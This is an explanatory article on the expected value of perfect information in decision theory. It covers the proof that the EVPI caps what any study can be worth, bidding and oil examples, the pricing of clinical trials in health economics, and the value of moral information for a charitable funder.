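# The expected value of perfect information: the most that learning can be worth to a decision

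## What perfect information is worth, and why no study can be worth more

In decision theory, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better a person can expect to do by learning the truth about an uncertain matter before choosing than by making the best choice now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard gave it its modern form in 1961, and people in medicine, conservation and engineering now use it when deciding whether to pay for research. It serves mainly as an upper limit, because no trial, survey, forecast or adviser can be worth more to a choice than certain knowledge of everything that bears on it. A study that costs more than the EVPI is therefore not worth paying for to inform that choice, however well designed it is.

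### The ice-cream seller

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains the idea with the example of Jonny, who has fifty ice creams and makes $1 on each one he sells. He can reserve a stall by the beach for $10. He will sell all fifty if the day is sunny and none if it rains, and he thinks the two are equally likely. With the stall, he either makes $40 or loses $10, for an average gain of $15. Staying at home brings him nothing, so he should take the stall.

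Suppose a weather service is never wrong. If it forecasts sun, Jonny takes the stall and makes $40, and if it forecasts rain, he stays at home and loses nothing. Before he hears the forecast, he can expect to make $20. Without the forecast he could expect $15, so the EVPI is $5.

All of that $5 comes from the rainy days. A sunny forecast doesn't change what Jonny does, but a rainy one, which he gets half the time, saves him $10. If he could sell forty ice creams even in the rain, he would take the stall whatever the forecast, so it would be worth nothing to him. It would also be worth nothing if he were too lazy ever to reserve a stall. The forecast is worth $5 to Jonny whatever it costs him, even if he can look it up for free.

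Real forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one is right 90% of the time, in both sun and rain. When this forecaster predicts sun, Jonny's credence in sun (the probability he gives to it) rises to 90% and the stall is worth $35 on average. When the forecaster predicts rain, the stall would lose him $5 on average, so he stays at home. The forecaster predicts sun half the time, so Jonny can expect $17.50, which is $2.50 more than he could expect without a forecast. That $2.50 is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain from a particular imperfect study or signal before subtracting its cost. This forecaster is worth only half as much as a perfect one, and one who is right less than 80% of the time is worth nothing, because Jonny would do at least as well to take the stall even after a prediction of rain.

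### The formula and the proof

Call each way the uncertain facts could turn out a state, s, and write u(a, s) for the result of act a in state s. Then

EVPI = E[maxₐ u(a, s)] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

where E is the average over states, weighted by the chooser's credences, and maxₐ picks the best act. The term on the left picks the best act in every state and then averages. The term on the right averages first and then has to settle on a single act for all the states.

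EVPI is also the expected loss from choosing wrongly now. If a* is the best act on present beliefs, the formula becomes the average of maxₐ u(a, s) − u(a*, s), the amount by which a* falls short of the best act in state s. Jonny's stall falls short by nothing in the sun and by $10 in the rain, which averages $5. Staying at home would fall short by $40 in the sun, or $20 on average. Boncompte Pons (2018), in *The expected value of perfect information in unrepeatable decision-making*, credits Klemens Szaniawski with showing in 1967 that EVPI always equals the smallest expected shortfall among the available acts. So a person can be very uncertain and still have a low EVPI, as long as they would lose little by being wrong.

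The proof of the ceiling takes two lines. Let y be whatever a study might report.

1. In every state, no act does better than the best act for that state: u(a, s) ≤ maxₐ u(a, s).
2. Average this over the states given y, choose the best act for each y, and average over the reports: E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | y]] ≤ E[maxₐ u(a, s)].

Subtracting the expected result of the best choice on current information from both sides leaves the EVSI on the left and the EVPI on the right. Perfect information lets the chooser match an act to each state, rather than only to each report from a study. The argument holds for any sample size, any method and any relation between reports and the truth, so a funder can work out this ceiling on a study's value before anyone has designed one.

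The value of a study can't fall below zero either. The chooser can always ignore the report and do a*, which gives the same expected result as having no report. Choosing the best act for each possible report does at least as well.

### Where the idea came from

*The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024) traces work on the value of information back to a 1926 note by Frank Ramsey. In 1959 Herman Chernoff and Lincoln Moses wrote about a "crystal ball" but did not calculate what it would be worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer did so in 1961, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*.

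Schlaifer had trained as a classical Greek scholar. According to Raiffa (2002) in *Decision Analysis*, Harvard Business School put Schlaifer in charge of statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer read the standard works on his own and decided they were wrong to separate inference from decisions. In 1958, he and Raiffa set out to show that whatever statisticians could do with long-run frequencies alone, they could do better with personal probabilities. Their resulting 1961 book includes a formula for the EVPI when the uncertainty is normally distributed.

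Raiffa taught the approach as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses an act, and then learns the truth, with a known payoff at the end of every path. Frequentist statisticians would not put probabilities on the result or on the truth, only on results given an assumed truth. Without those probabilities, a planner cannot average the payoffs to find an experiment's expected value before running it. Rice's Stanford thesis, *The Economics of Decision Making* (1974), credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with treating the parameters of a probability distribution as random variables. This lets a planner reason about what a study will find before running it.

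Ronald Howard, who supervised that thesis, came to the subject from engineering. His 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" begins by criticizing Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone. On Shannon's measure, news that you have lost all your money and news that there is whale steak for supper carry the same information if they were equally likely. Howard argued that a theory that ignores consequences could not describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker. He instead imagined a clairvoyant who can reveal the exact value of any uncertain quantity, and asked what the decision-maker should pay for the answer.

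The clairvoyant can also answer one question and stay silent on the rest. This is partial perfect information, and its value (the EVPPI) is the expected gain from knowing one uncertain quantity, or a few, while the others stay uncertain. For a quantity x,

EVPPI = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x]] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The EVPPI can never exceed the EVPI, since learning x is itself a kind of study. The EVPPI is also the most that any study bearing on x alone can be worth, where "x alone" means that a chooser who already knew x would learn nothing more about the other quantities from the study's report.

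### The contractor's bid

Howard's example was a contractor bidding for a job against rivals. Bids are sealed and the lowest wins. The contractor is unsure what the job will cost and what the lowest rival bid will be. Suppose the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the two are independent.

With no further information, a bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and earns b − 1/2 on average when it wins. Expected profit is (b − 1/2)(1 − b/2), which is highest at b = 5/4, where it comes to 27/96. If the contractor learns the cost c first, the quantity to maximise is (b − c)(1 − b/2), and the best bid is 1 + c/2. If the contractor learns the lowest rival bid r, the best plan is to go just under it whenever r is above the average cost of 1/2, and otherwise to let the job go. Averaging the profit in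 each case gives these figures:

| Known before bidding | Best bid | Expected profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Own cost, c | 1 + c/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| Lowest rival bid, r | just under r, if r is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | just under r, if r is above c | 56/96 | 29/96 |

If one unit is a million dollars, perfect information about the cost is worth about $10,400 and perfect information about the rivals about $281,000. If a surveyor offers to determine the cost for $20,000, the contractor can decline without asking about the survey. Although the contractor is very unsure of the cost, knowing it is worth so little because it would only move the bid between 1 and 3/2, and the best blind bid is already in the middle of that range.

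Knowing both facts is worth 29/96, but their separate values sum to only 28/96. Once the contractor knows the rivals' bid, the cost determines whether the job is worth taking at all, so learning the cost is worth twice as much as it was alone. A more extreme example is a prize for guessing whether two tossed coins match. Knowing how one coin landed is worth nothing, but knowing both is worth half the prize. Samson, Wirth and Rickard (1989), in *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis*, found that values add only under certain conditions. Keisler (2005), in *Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors*, derived conditions under which two independent risks are worth more to resolve together than apart, for choices between two acts. A low EVPPI for each item on a list therefore doesn't prove that learning the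 whole list is worth little.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the chooser maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome. Boncompte Pons cites a 1988 result by Peter Wakker that information sometimes has negative value for agents who violate the independence axiom, one of the rules of expected utility. The axiom says, roughly, that mixing the same third gamble into two others should not reverse a preference between them.

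The calculation also assumes a fixed list of acts. If a study leads the contractor to think of a cheaper way to build, the calculation leaves out that gain. It also covers only one decision, so if a survey for this year's bid helps with next year's bids too, that extra value isn't counted. MacAskill and colleagues also exclude peace of mind, which can make it reasonable to find something out even when the answer won't change the decision.

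The last condition is that nobody else reacts to what the chooser learns. In the bidding case, a rival's reaction can make information harmful. Suppose the contractor has one rival, who can do the job for next to nothing, and a spy will show the contractor the rival's bid. If the spy stays secret, the contractor's expected profit doubles from 27/96 to 54/96, as in the table. If the rival finds out about the spy, the rival can't win with a bid above 1/2, because the contractor will see it and bid just below it. So the rival bids a little under 1/2. The contractor would expect to lose money by beating that bid, and so earns nothing, which is 27/96 less than without the spy, even before any fee.

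Ignoring the spy's report doesn't help, since the rival has already moved. The proof that information can't hurt assumes fixed probabilities for the states, but here they depend on whether the contractor has the information. A contractor who could convince the rival that there was no spy would be back at 27/96.

### Would anyone pay that much?

Boncompte Pons objects that EVPI often gives a price no sensible person would pay. Her main example is a textbook problem about a company whose land has a one-in-four chance of holding oil. The company can sell the land for $90,000, or it can drill for $100,000 and take in $800,000 if there is oil. Drilling earns $100,000 on average, so a company that cares only about average profit will drill. With perfect information, it would drill if there was oil and sell if there was not, earning $242,500 on average. The EVPI is the difference, $142,500. But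 drilling also reveals whether there is oil and costs only $100,000, so she sees no reason for the company to pay more than that for a report.

One reply is that a dry hole really costs $190,000, because the company has also given up the sale, and three quarters of that is $142,500. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano accept this arithmetic but still doubt that a manager would pay. They cap the price at the smallest of the EVPI, the loss the buyer wants to avoid (here $100,000) and the best payoff available in the worst state (here $90,000), so that the buyer can always cover the cost of the report. The last of these limits seems much too strict. When it rains, Jonny's best option is to stay at home with a payoff of zero, so under this rule he should pay nothing for a forecast that would save him $10 half the time.

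Boncompte Pons also argues that averages mean little for a decision made only once. The company will either make $700,000 or lose $100,000 from drilling, and will never earn the average of $100,000. This is true, but the one-in-four chance was itself a geologist's judgement about a single piece of land, and Raiffa and Schlaifer built their method to use such judgements.

The objection is stronger on risk. The $142,500 is the top price for a buyer who doesn't mind risk, and most people do. For anyone else, the price has to go inside the utility function. The top price is then the P at which paying P and acting on the truth has the same expected utility as the best choice without the report. Boncompte Pons considers risk aversion in a footnote and thinks it fails to rescue the EVPI. With a utility of √(x + 100,000), where x is profit in dollars, she gets $113,074, still more than the cost of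 drilling. However, that figure is the difference between the sure sum as good as having the report for free and the sure sum as good as having no report. It ignores that a buyer who has paid is poorer in every state, and so feels a bad outcome more. Solving for the price itself gives about $98,800, just under the cost of drilling. Her other example, a logarithmic utility, gives about $82,000 by her method and about $68,800 as a price. Even so, the $98,800 is above the $90,000 cap, so a cautious buyer could reasonably pay more than the cap allows.

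The choice of measure can also change which study looks best. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the buying price and the gain in expected utility are guaranteed to rank sources of information in the same order only when the utility function is linear or exponential.

Aversion to risk can also raise the price a company should be willing to pay. A company that pays $142,500 and acts on the truth ends up with either $557,500 or a loss of $52,500. Drilling blind has the same odds and the same average, but a wider spread. A company that is only slightly averse to risk, and would still drill blind, should therefore be willing to pay a little more than $142,500 for the report. So the EVPI in dollars is not a limit for every buyer, although the ceiling in utility still is. If u in the proof is replaced with the utility of the outcome after paying P, the same two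 lines show that acting on a study bought for P can't beat acting on the truth bought for P. Anyone who should pay P for a study should therefore be willing to pay at least P for the truth.

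## A health service deciding whether to pay for another trial

A national health service must choose between treatments before anyone is certain which is better, and must decide whether finding out is worth the money. Health economists base both decisions on net benefit, which is the value of the health a treatment brings, at the price the service will pay for it, minus the treatment's cost. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. If a new drug adds a tenth of a QALY and costs £1,500 more than the old one, then at £20,000 per QALY, a common price in Britain, the extra health is worth £2,000 and the new drug's net benefit is £500 higher.

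### Choosing a treatment without a significance test

Medical researchers usually ask whether a difference between treatments is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large. Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that this test should play no part in the choice of treatment. The service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, and consider uncertainty only when deciding separately whether more research is worth its cost.

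The service can't put off choosing a treatment, because patients get the old one while it waits for better evidence. According to *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a commentary on Claxton's paper, the losses from the two possible mistakes are symmetrical, so it makes no difference which treatment is current practice. A significance test is not symmetrical, because a service that relies on it keeps the old treatment unless the evidence for the new one is strong.

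In a Scottish trial of infertility treatments, insemination led to six more live births per 100 women than no treatment did, at £5,604 per extra birth, according to Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*. The difference in births was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). An analyst who therefore counted it as zero would recommend no treatment, which is cheaper, and would see almost no value in further research. Under Claxton's rule, a service willing to pay £10,000 for an extra birth should offer insemination, and perfect information would be worth £11.4 million across the UK.

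The decision to adopt a treatment and the decision to fund another trial sometimes affect each other. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an account of research by Claxton and others there, describes two cases in which a service should hold back a treatment that looks worthwhile. The first is when widespread use would make a valuable trial harder to run, and the second is when adoption commits money that the service can't recover if it later drops the treatment. For similar reasons, Dakin and Wordsworth would hesitate over a nasal steroid for children with glue ear. It cost only £347 per extra child cured, but the children on it had slightly fewer QALYs than those on placebo, at slightly higher cost.

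### Pricing a trial

Suppose present evidence suggests that a new treatment's net benefit is £200 per patient higher than the old one's, and the uncertainty about this average difference follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £1,000. The new treatment then has only a 58% chance of being better. The difference would not be significant by any conventional test, but keeping the old treatment for that reason has an expected cost of £200 per patient.

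For a mean difference m and a standard deviation s,

EVPI = s × L(D), where D = |m|/s and L(D) = φ(D) − D(1 − Φ(D))

Here φ(D) is the height of the standard normal curve at D, and Φ(D) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of D. The formula appears in Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book, and *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) traces it to Schlaifer's work of 1959. It gives the average loss from choosing the treatment that is ahead, where the loss is zero if that treatment really is better and the true difference if it is not. In the example D is 0.2 and L(D) is 0.391 − 0.2 × 0.421, or 0.307, so the EVPI is about £307 per patient.

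One good trial can guide the treatment of every later patient. The population EVPI is therefore the EVPI per patient multiplied by the number of patients the decision will affect, with later years discounted. For 10,000 patients a year over ten years, discounted at 3.5% a year from the second year, the population EVPI is about £26 million.

A real trial will be worth less than perfect information. Bickel shows that if a study's result has a correlation of ρ with the truth, its value follows from the same formula with ρs in place of s. For a correlation of 0.5 this gives £115 per patient, or about £10 million in all. That is only 38% of the value of perfect information, and the share falls further when one option is well ahead. In Bickel's example, an oil company values a well at $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and can buy a seismic survey with a correlation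 of 0.5 for $2 million. That price is about half the value of perfect information, which is almost $4 million, but by the formula the survey is worth only about $0.8 million to a company that doesn't mind risk.

A larger trial has a higher correlation with the truth, but each extra patient adds less. Suppose that 400 patients would give the correlation of 0.5, and that each patient in the trial costs £5,000:

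| Patients in trial | Correlation with truth | Value to population | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | £9.9m | £2m | £7.9m |
| 1,200 | 0.71 | £16.6m | £6m | £10.6m |
| 3,600 | 0.87 | £21.9m | £18m | £3.9m |

All three trials cost less than the £26 million ceiling, but the most accurate is the worst buy. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2001) treats an EVPI above the cost of research as necessary but not sufficient to justify a trial. The funder still has to find the size and design whose value exceeds its cost by the most.

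### Finding out which quantity to study

Most treatment decisions involve many uncertain quantities, and the net benefits rarely follow a simple curve. Analysts therefore give each quantity a probability distribution, draw a value from each distribution, and use a model to calculate the net benefit of every option. They repeat this thousands of times, treating each run as one state.

Eeren, Schawo and colleagues (2015), in *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions*, set out the arithmetic run by run. Their example comes from crime prevention, but the method is the one that health economists use. They compared two Dutch programmes for young offenders, a foster home called the Course House and a course of family therapy, and priced each year without criminal activity at €71,700. They chose the data only to illustrate the method. The first five of their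 10,000 runs look like this:

| Run | Net benefit, Course House | Net benefit, family therapy | Loss from choosing Course House |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €481,000 | €650,000 | €169,000 |
| 2 | €553,800 | €710,300 | €156,500 |
| 3 | €513,800 | €768,000 | €254,200 |
| 4 | €717,500 | €562,700 | €0 |
| 5 | €516,200 | €671,000 | €154,800 |
| Average of all 10,000 | €641,200 | €618,700 | €46,000 |

The Course House has the higher average, so it is the better choice now, even though it does worse in four of these five runs. The average loss from choosing it, €46,000, is the EVPI per adolescent. The decision would affect 3,820 adolescents over five years, after discounting, so the total EVPI is €176 million.

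An analyst can use the same runs to find which quantity to study. To calculate the value of learning one quantity alone (the EVPPI), the analyst needs each option's expected net benefit at every value the quantity might take. The obvious way is to fix the quantity at one value, simulate everything else thousands of times, and repeat for the next value. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, describe a much quicker method by Strong, Oakley and Brennan. The analyst uses the original runs to fit a curve that predicts each option's net benefit from the quantity, and takes the higher of the predicted net benefits in each run. The EVPPI is the average of these minus the expected net benefit of the best choice now.

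In the Dutch example, knowing how often young people from the Course House stop or resume offending is worth €125 million. The same knowledge about family therapy is worth €91 million, and knowing the exact cost of the Course House is worth €28 million. Every other group of quantities, including the cost of the offenders' health care, is worth almost nothing. A funder using these figures would pay for a study of reoffending, not of health care costs. The three large values add up to €244 million, more than the €176 million for knowing everything, because learning about one programme will often settle the choice without learning about the other. In the contractor's case, by contrast, resolving both unknowns was worth more than the sum of resolving each alone.

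### The bladder study and a later trial

The Bladder Ultrasound Study (BUS) applied these methods to a real choice about how to test women with an overactive bladder, a condition that affects about one person in seven. When simple treatments fail, British guidelines recommend urodynamics, an invasive half-hour test of how the bladder behaves as it fills, before surgery or injections. BUS recruited 687 women at 22 UK hospitals to see whether an ultrasound measurement of the bladder wall could replace this test. In *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder*, Goranitis, Barton and colleagues (2016) then modelled costs and health over five years, with 10,000 simulation runs. There was little published evidence on success rates after a wrong diagnosis, so they asked eight experts.

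Their first analysis compared three ways of choosing a treatment for every woman: urodynamics, ultrasound, or her clinical history alone. The second added strategies that test only some women. The table gives the first three strategies and the best of the new ones, with net benefits worked out from the study's rounded costs and QALYs:

| Strategy | Cost per woman | QALYs | Net benefit at £20,000 per QALY |
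|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound for all | £5,947 | 3.621 | £66,470 |
| History alone for all | £5,801 | 3.691 | £68,020 |
| Urodynamics for all | £4,524 | 3.669 | £68,860 |
| Urodynamics only if history suggests mixed incontinence | £5,126 | 3.717 | £69,210 |

Goranitis and colleagues assumed that the decision would affect 54,000 women a year for ten years. At £20,000 per QALY, they estimated the population EVPI at £98 million in the first analysis and £40 million in the second. The strategies added in the second analysis include one that does well in most of the runs, so a service that adopts it has less to lose if that choice is wrong. Adding options can also raise the EVPI. When the team counted women successfully treated instead of QALYs, and valued each successful treatment at £28,000, the EVPI rose from £36 million in the first analysis to £77 million in the second.

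The EVPI also depends on the price of a QALY, and in the second analysis its curve has a local peak at £12,700. Below that price, urodynamics for all has the higher expected net benefit. Above it, selective testing does, because the service is willing to pay for the extra health. At £12,700 the two are equal on present evidence, so the chance of choosing wrongly is high. In the normal formula, D is then zero and L(D) reaches its maximum of 0.399. The curve can rise above this peak at higher prices, because a higher price also increases the loss from a wrong choice. In the Dutch example, the curve has a local peak of €127 million at €39,000 per crime-free year, where the two programmes are equal, but it is higher still at €71,700.

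*Invasive urodynamic investigations in the management of women with refractory overactive bladder* (Abdel-Fattah, Chapple and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of FUTURE, a later randomised trial that tested part of the same choice. The trial assigned 1,099 women at 63 UK hospitals either to urodynamics plus a thorough clinical assessment or to the assessment alone. After 15 months, 23.6% of the women assigned to urodynamics and 22.7% of the others said they were much or very much improved. Urodynamics cost £42,643 per QALY gained and had a 34% chance of being worthwhile at £20,000 per QALY. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of invasive urodynamic studies for overactive bladder in women*, Bell-Gorrod, Thokala and colleagues (2025) used a lifetime model based on the trial and found that urodynamics cost £1,380 more per woman and gave 0.002 fewer QALYs.

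So the best evidence now favours dropping routine use of the test, whereas the first BUS analysis gave the test a 72% chance of being the best of the three strategies. In the BUS model, urodynamics saved £1,278 per woman compared with history alone, by avoiding expensive, unnecessary treatment. Goranitis and colleagues had warned that they might be overstating the case for the test, because doctors in practice use bladder diaries as well as history. FUTURE did not try ultrasound or the selective strategy that came out best in the second analysis, but it does make selective testing look less promising. According to EMJ's *Urodynamics Adds No Benefit in Treating Overactive Bladder*, the test changed the diagnosis for 13% of women without improving outcomes.

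### How far to trust the total

Population EVPI depends heavily on how long the question will stay open. If a better treatment arrives after five years instead of ten, the £26 million in the earlier example falls to £14 million. Research also takes time. FUTURE enrolled its first patients in November 2017 and published its main results in March 2025. If the £10 million study took seven of the ten years to report, only patients in the last three years would benefit, and the study's value would fall to £2.6 million.

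Overconfidence does as much damage. An analyst who puts the standard deviation at £300 instead of £1,000 will get an EVPI of £45 per patient, or £3.9 million in all, and will turn down a £5 million trial that may be worth twice its cost. Mistakes in the model's structure can have the same effect. Goranitis and colleagues assumed that women whose symptoms cleared up would stay well for the rest of the five years. Every run of the model shares that assumption, so the EVPI leaves out the chance that it is false. A low EVPI is a good reason to refuse a trial only if the model allows for the main ways it could be wrong.

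The calculation also assumes that doctors follow the evidence. Suppose all the doctors in the example still use the old treatment. Without any new research, persuading them to switch would be worth £200 per patient, or £17 million, which is more than the £10 million study is worth. In *Expected health benefits of additional evidence*, Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2013) argue more generally that acting on existing evidence can improve health more than gathering new evidence. A trial could be worth more than the EVPI if nothing else would persuade the doctors, because the EVPI measures gains over the best present choice, not over what doctors actually do. But Claxton and colleagues think it inappropriate to keep running trials for this purpose when there are other ways to change practice.

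Doctors may also ignore a small difference once they know about it. If they would give up the new treatment only after learning that it was at least £500 worse than the old one, perfect information would be worth £264 per patient instead of £307.

### When patients differ

Population EVPI, as used here, measures the value of resolving uncertainty about a treatment's average effect. Suppose a drug is worth £2,000 to half of patients and does £2,000 of harm to the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which patients it will help. If researchers already know the average effect is zero, the EVPI for the choice between giving the drug to everyone and giving it to no one is zero. But a blood test that identified the two groups would be worth £1,000 per patient, because the service could give the drug only to those it helps.

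Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research*, measured the value of both kinds of research on the same scale. They simulated 10,000 patients with a hypothetical disease and three possible treatments. Perfect information about the averages (the EVPI) was worth $8,271 per patient. Knowing how each patient would fare, with the averages still uncertain, was worth between $22,676 and $76,297. The range is wide because no one can observe how a patient would have done on the treatments they didn't get, so the researchers tried many assumptions about how far patients who do well on one treatment also do well on the others. Some research into individual differences was worth less than the EVPI. Predicting only which patients would reach the more serious stage of the disease was worth at most $5,634.

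The larger figures are also ceilings, probably well above what research could achieve. They assume that researchers could foresee each patient's whole course, including the part that is luck, and no blood test will do that. They don't contradict the proof that EVPI is a limit, because treating patients differently adds new options to the list. BUS shows how much this can matter even without new research. Its first EVPI of £98 million, calculated for the original three options, works out at a little over £200 per woman. Selective testing, which uses only the history that doctors already take, had an expected net benefit about £350 per woman higher than urodynamics for all, so in that model adding it was worth more than perfect information about the original three.

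### Use by NICE and research funders

The University of York reports that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on treatments for the NHS, recommended value-of-information analysis in its 2008 and 2013 methods guides. The university also reports that its researchers were working with Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) to make the method a routine part of ranking research topics, and that a US funder with $3.8 billion to spend was drawing on the method's principles.

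Glynn (2019) was still developing quicker versions of the method, using six past proposals from the NIHR. *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?* (2020), an editorial in the health economics journal *Value in Health*, said that funders had been slow to take up quantitative methods of any kind. Some studies look back at finished trials. In *Methods to place a value on additional evidence are illustrated*, McKenna, Griffin and colleagues (2016) studied CRASH, a trial of steroids after head injury. Before the trial, uncertainty about the treatment was causing an expected 40 deaths a year, and they estimate that the NHS would have had to spend another £205 million elsewhere to gain as much health as CRASH brought. It is unclear how often such figures decide grants in 2026.

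All these sums depend on the price of a QALY, which is in dispute. Occam Research's *Policy Pantomime* reports that nearly 400 health economists, policymakers, NICE representatives and people from industry took part in a London symposium in February 2026 on a change to NICE's threshold. A new threshold changes the value of past research as well as which treatments the NHS should buy, and some trials that once cost more than the EVPI could now cost less than it.

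## A foundation choosing between malaria nets and hen welfare

The health service was unsure about facts, such as how often a treatment works. A funder may also be unsure about what matters. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the value of settling a moral question can be calculated in the same way as the value of settling a factual one. They use "moral information" for anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, such as an argument, an intuition or an experience.

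In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give to one of two causes. The Against Malaria Foundation provides bed nets and gains one QALY for every $100, or 100,000 QALYs in all. Campaigns against keeping hens in cages let 3,800 hens live outside a cage for their roughly one year of life for every $100. She is 99% sure that a hen's year outside a cage has no moral value, but has a 1% credence that it is worth a hundredth of a QALY. If it is, the campaigns would bring the equivalent of 3.8 million QALYs. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 QALYs, so on her present beliefs she should fund the nets.

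Suppose she could learn for certain which view is right. She would have a 99% chance of still choosing nets and a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million QALYs, so the EVPI is 37,000 QALYs. Gaining that many QALYs from nets would cost $3.7 million, so she should pay up to that amount if it comes on top of the $10 million. If it has to come out of the $10 million, each dollar left after paying does, on average, 1.37 times as much good as a dollar given without the information. She should then pay at most 1 − 1/1.37, or 27% of the budget, however large the budget is.

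### How fast the value falls

In practice she can only read what philosophers have written and see which side most of them take. Suppose she thinks the majority is right with probability r, whichever view is true. As long as the result is above zero, reading them is worth

37,000r − 99,000(1 − r) QALYs

The first term is the expected gain from switching when hens do matter. The second is the expected loss from giving up the nets because of a false alarm.

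| Reliability of philosophers | Value in QALYs | Most to pay on top of the grant | Most to pay from a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 | $3.7m | 27% |
| 90% | 23,400 | $2.3m | 19% |
| 80% | 9,800 | $1.0m | 9% |
| 75% | 3,000 | $0.3m | 3% |
| 70% | 0 | $0 | 0% |

The value reaches zero when r is 99/136, or about 73%. If r is lower, she should buy nets whatever the philosophers conclude. At 70%, for example, a verdict in favour of hens would raise her credence to only 2.3%, and the campaigns would still be worth less than the nets.

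The value falls so fast because she starts out nearly sure that hens don't matter, so most verdicts in their favour would be false alarms. Even at 90% reliability, such a verdict would raise her credence that they matter to only 8.3%. She should still switch, because an 8.3% chance of 3.8 million QALYs is worth more than 100,000 QALYs for certain.

These figures give both kinds of mistake the same probability. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which kind philosophers are more likely to make, and here the value of a source depends heavily on the answer. A source that never raised a false alarm would be worth 18,500 QALYs even if it missed half the time when hens did matter. But a source that never missed would be worth nothing if it raised a false alarm 40% of the time when hens didn't matter.

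### A rule for two acts and two states

Because EVPI equals the smallest expected loss from choosing wrongly, it is quick to find when there are two acts and each is best in one of two states. Each act's expected loss is the chance that it is the wrong one, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, and the EVPI is the smaller of the two. If p is the credence that hens matter, then in QALYs

EVPI = min[3,700,000p, 100,000(1 − p)]

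At a credence of 1%, the two losses are 37,000 and 99,000 QALYs. They are equal at a credence of 1/38, or 2.6%, where she would be indifferent between the two grants and the EVPI peaks at about 97,000 QALYs. At a credence of 50%, where she is most unsure about hens, the EVPI is only 50,000 QALYs.

A second example from the same chapter is close to such a peak. Sophie can become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives, or work for a charity and save a hundred lives abroad. She is 95% sure that helping her family matters a hundred times as much as helping strangers, and has a 5% credence that the two matter equally. On MacAskill and colleagues' scale, law is worth 660 units and charity work 595. The expected loss is 467 units from choosing law and 532 from choosing charity work, so the EVPI is 467. She should therefore be willing to give up 41% of a forty-year career, or more than sixteen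 years, to study ethics, if study were certain to reveal the truth.

She would be indifferent at a credence of 5.7%, so her 5% is close to the point where information is worth most. MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend that she study for sixteen years, because she might learn most of what she needs in a few, and by starting late she could lose the late-career years when people often achieve most.

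### Objections to putting a price on moral information

MacAskill and colleagues accept that they invented the credences. They reply that the other figures are realistic, and that the leaders of Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, could once have held roughly these views. They also say the example shows only that moral information *can* be worth a lot. It does show that, but a small change in the credence greatly changes the value. If the credence were 0.1% instead of 1%, perfect information would be worth $370,000, and philosophers would have to be more than 96% reliable for their views to be worth anything.

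They also agree that nobody should end up certain about a controversial moral view, which is why they work through the case of imperfect information. But they reply that study can still change people's minds a great deal, and for good reasons. For example, they say philosophical arguments have persuaded many people that they have a duty to give away much of their money. They suggest estimating the chance of such a change from how often past research has changed one's mind.

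The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggested to them that these changes might be a sign of overconfidence instead of learning. They answer that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should, and that anyone who studies moral philosophy meets more arguments than they otherwise would. This is a good reason to think that study helps, but it doesn't show how much. Nobody can check philosophers' record against the moral truth the way the ice-cream seller could check a forecaster's record against the weather. In this example, the difference between 73% and 90% reliability is worth $2.3 million.

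The result also depends on how she compares one moral theory with another. The example assumes that a QALY is worth the same on both views. Suppose the first view, which she thinks is 99% likely, gives a hen's year outside a cage a millionth of the value of a QALY, instead of none. The second view then rates hens 10,000 times higher relative to people, either because hens matter 10,000 times more than on the first view or because people matter 10,000 times less. If hens matter more, perfect information is still worth $3.7 million. If people matter less, a wrong choice would lose the equivalent of only 370 QALYs as the first view values them, and a 1% chance of avoiding that loss is worth about $370.

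MacAskill and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss vegetarianism. They treat the two comparisons as separate moral theories and say a person can have some credence in both. How much credence to give each is then mostly an ethical question. If she split her 1% evenly between them, perfect information would still be worth about half of the $3.7 million, nearly all of it from the theory on which more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues have some sympathy with letting that theory dominate, but they worry about fanaticism if her credence in it is very small.

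### When no likely answer would move the money

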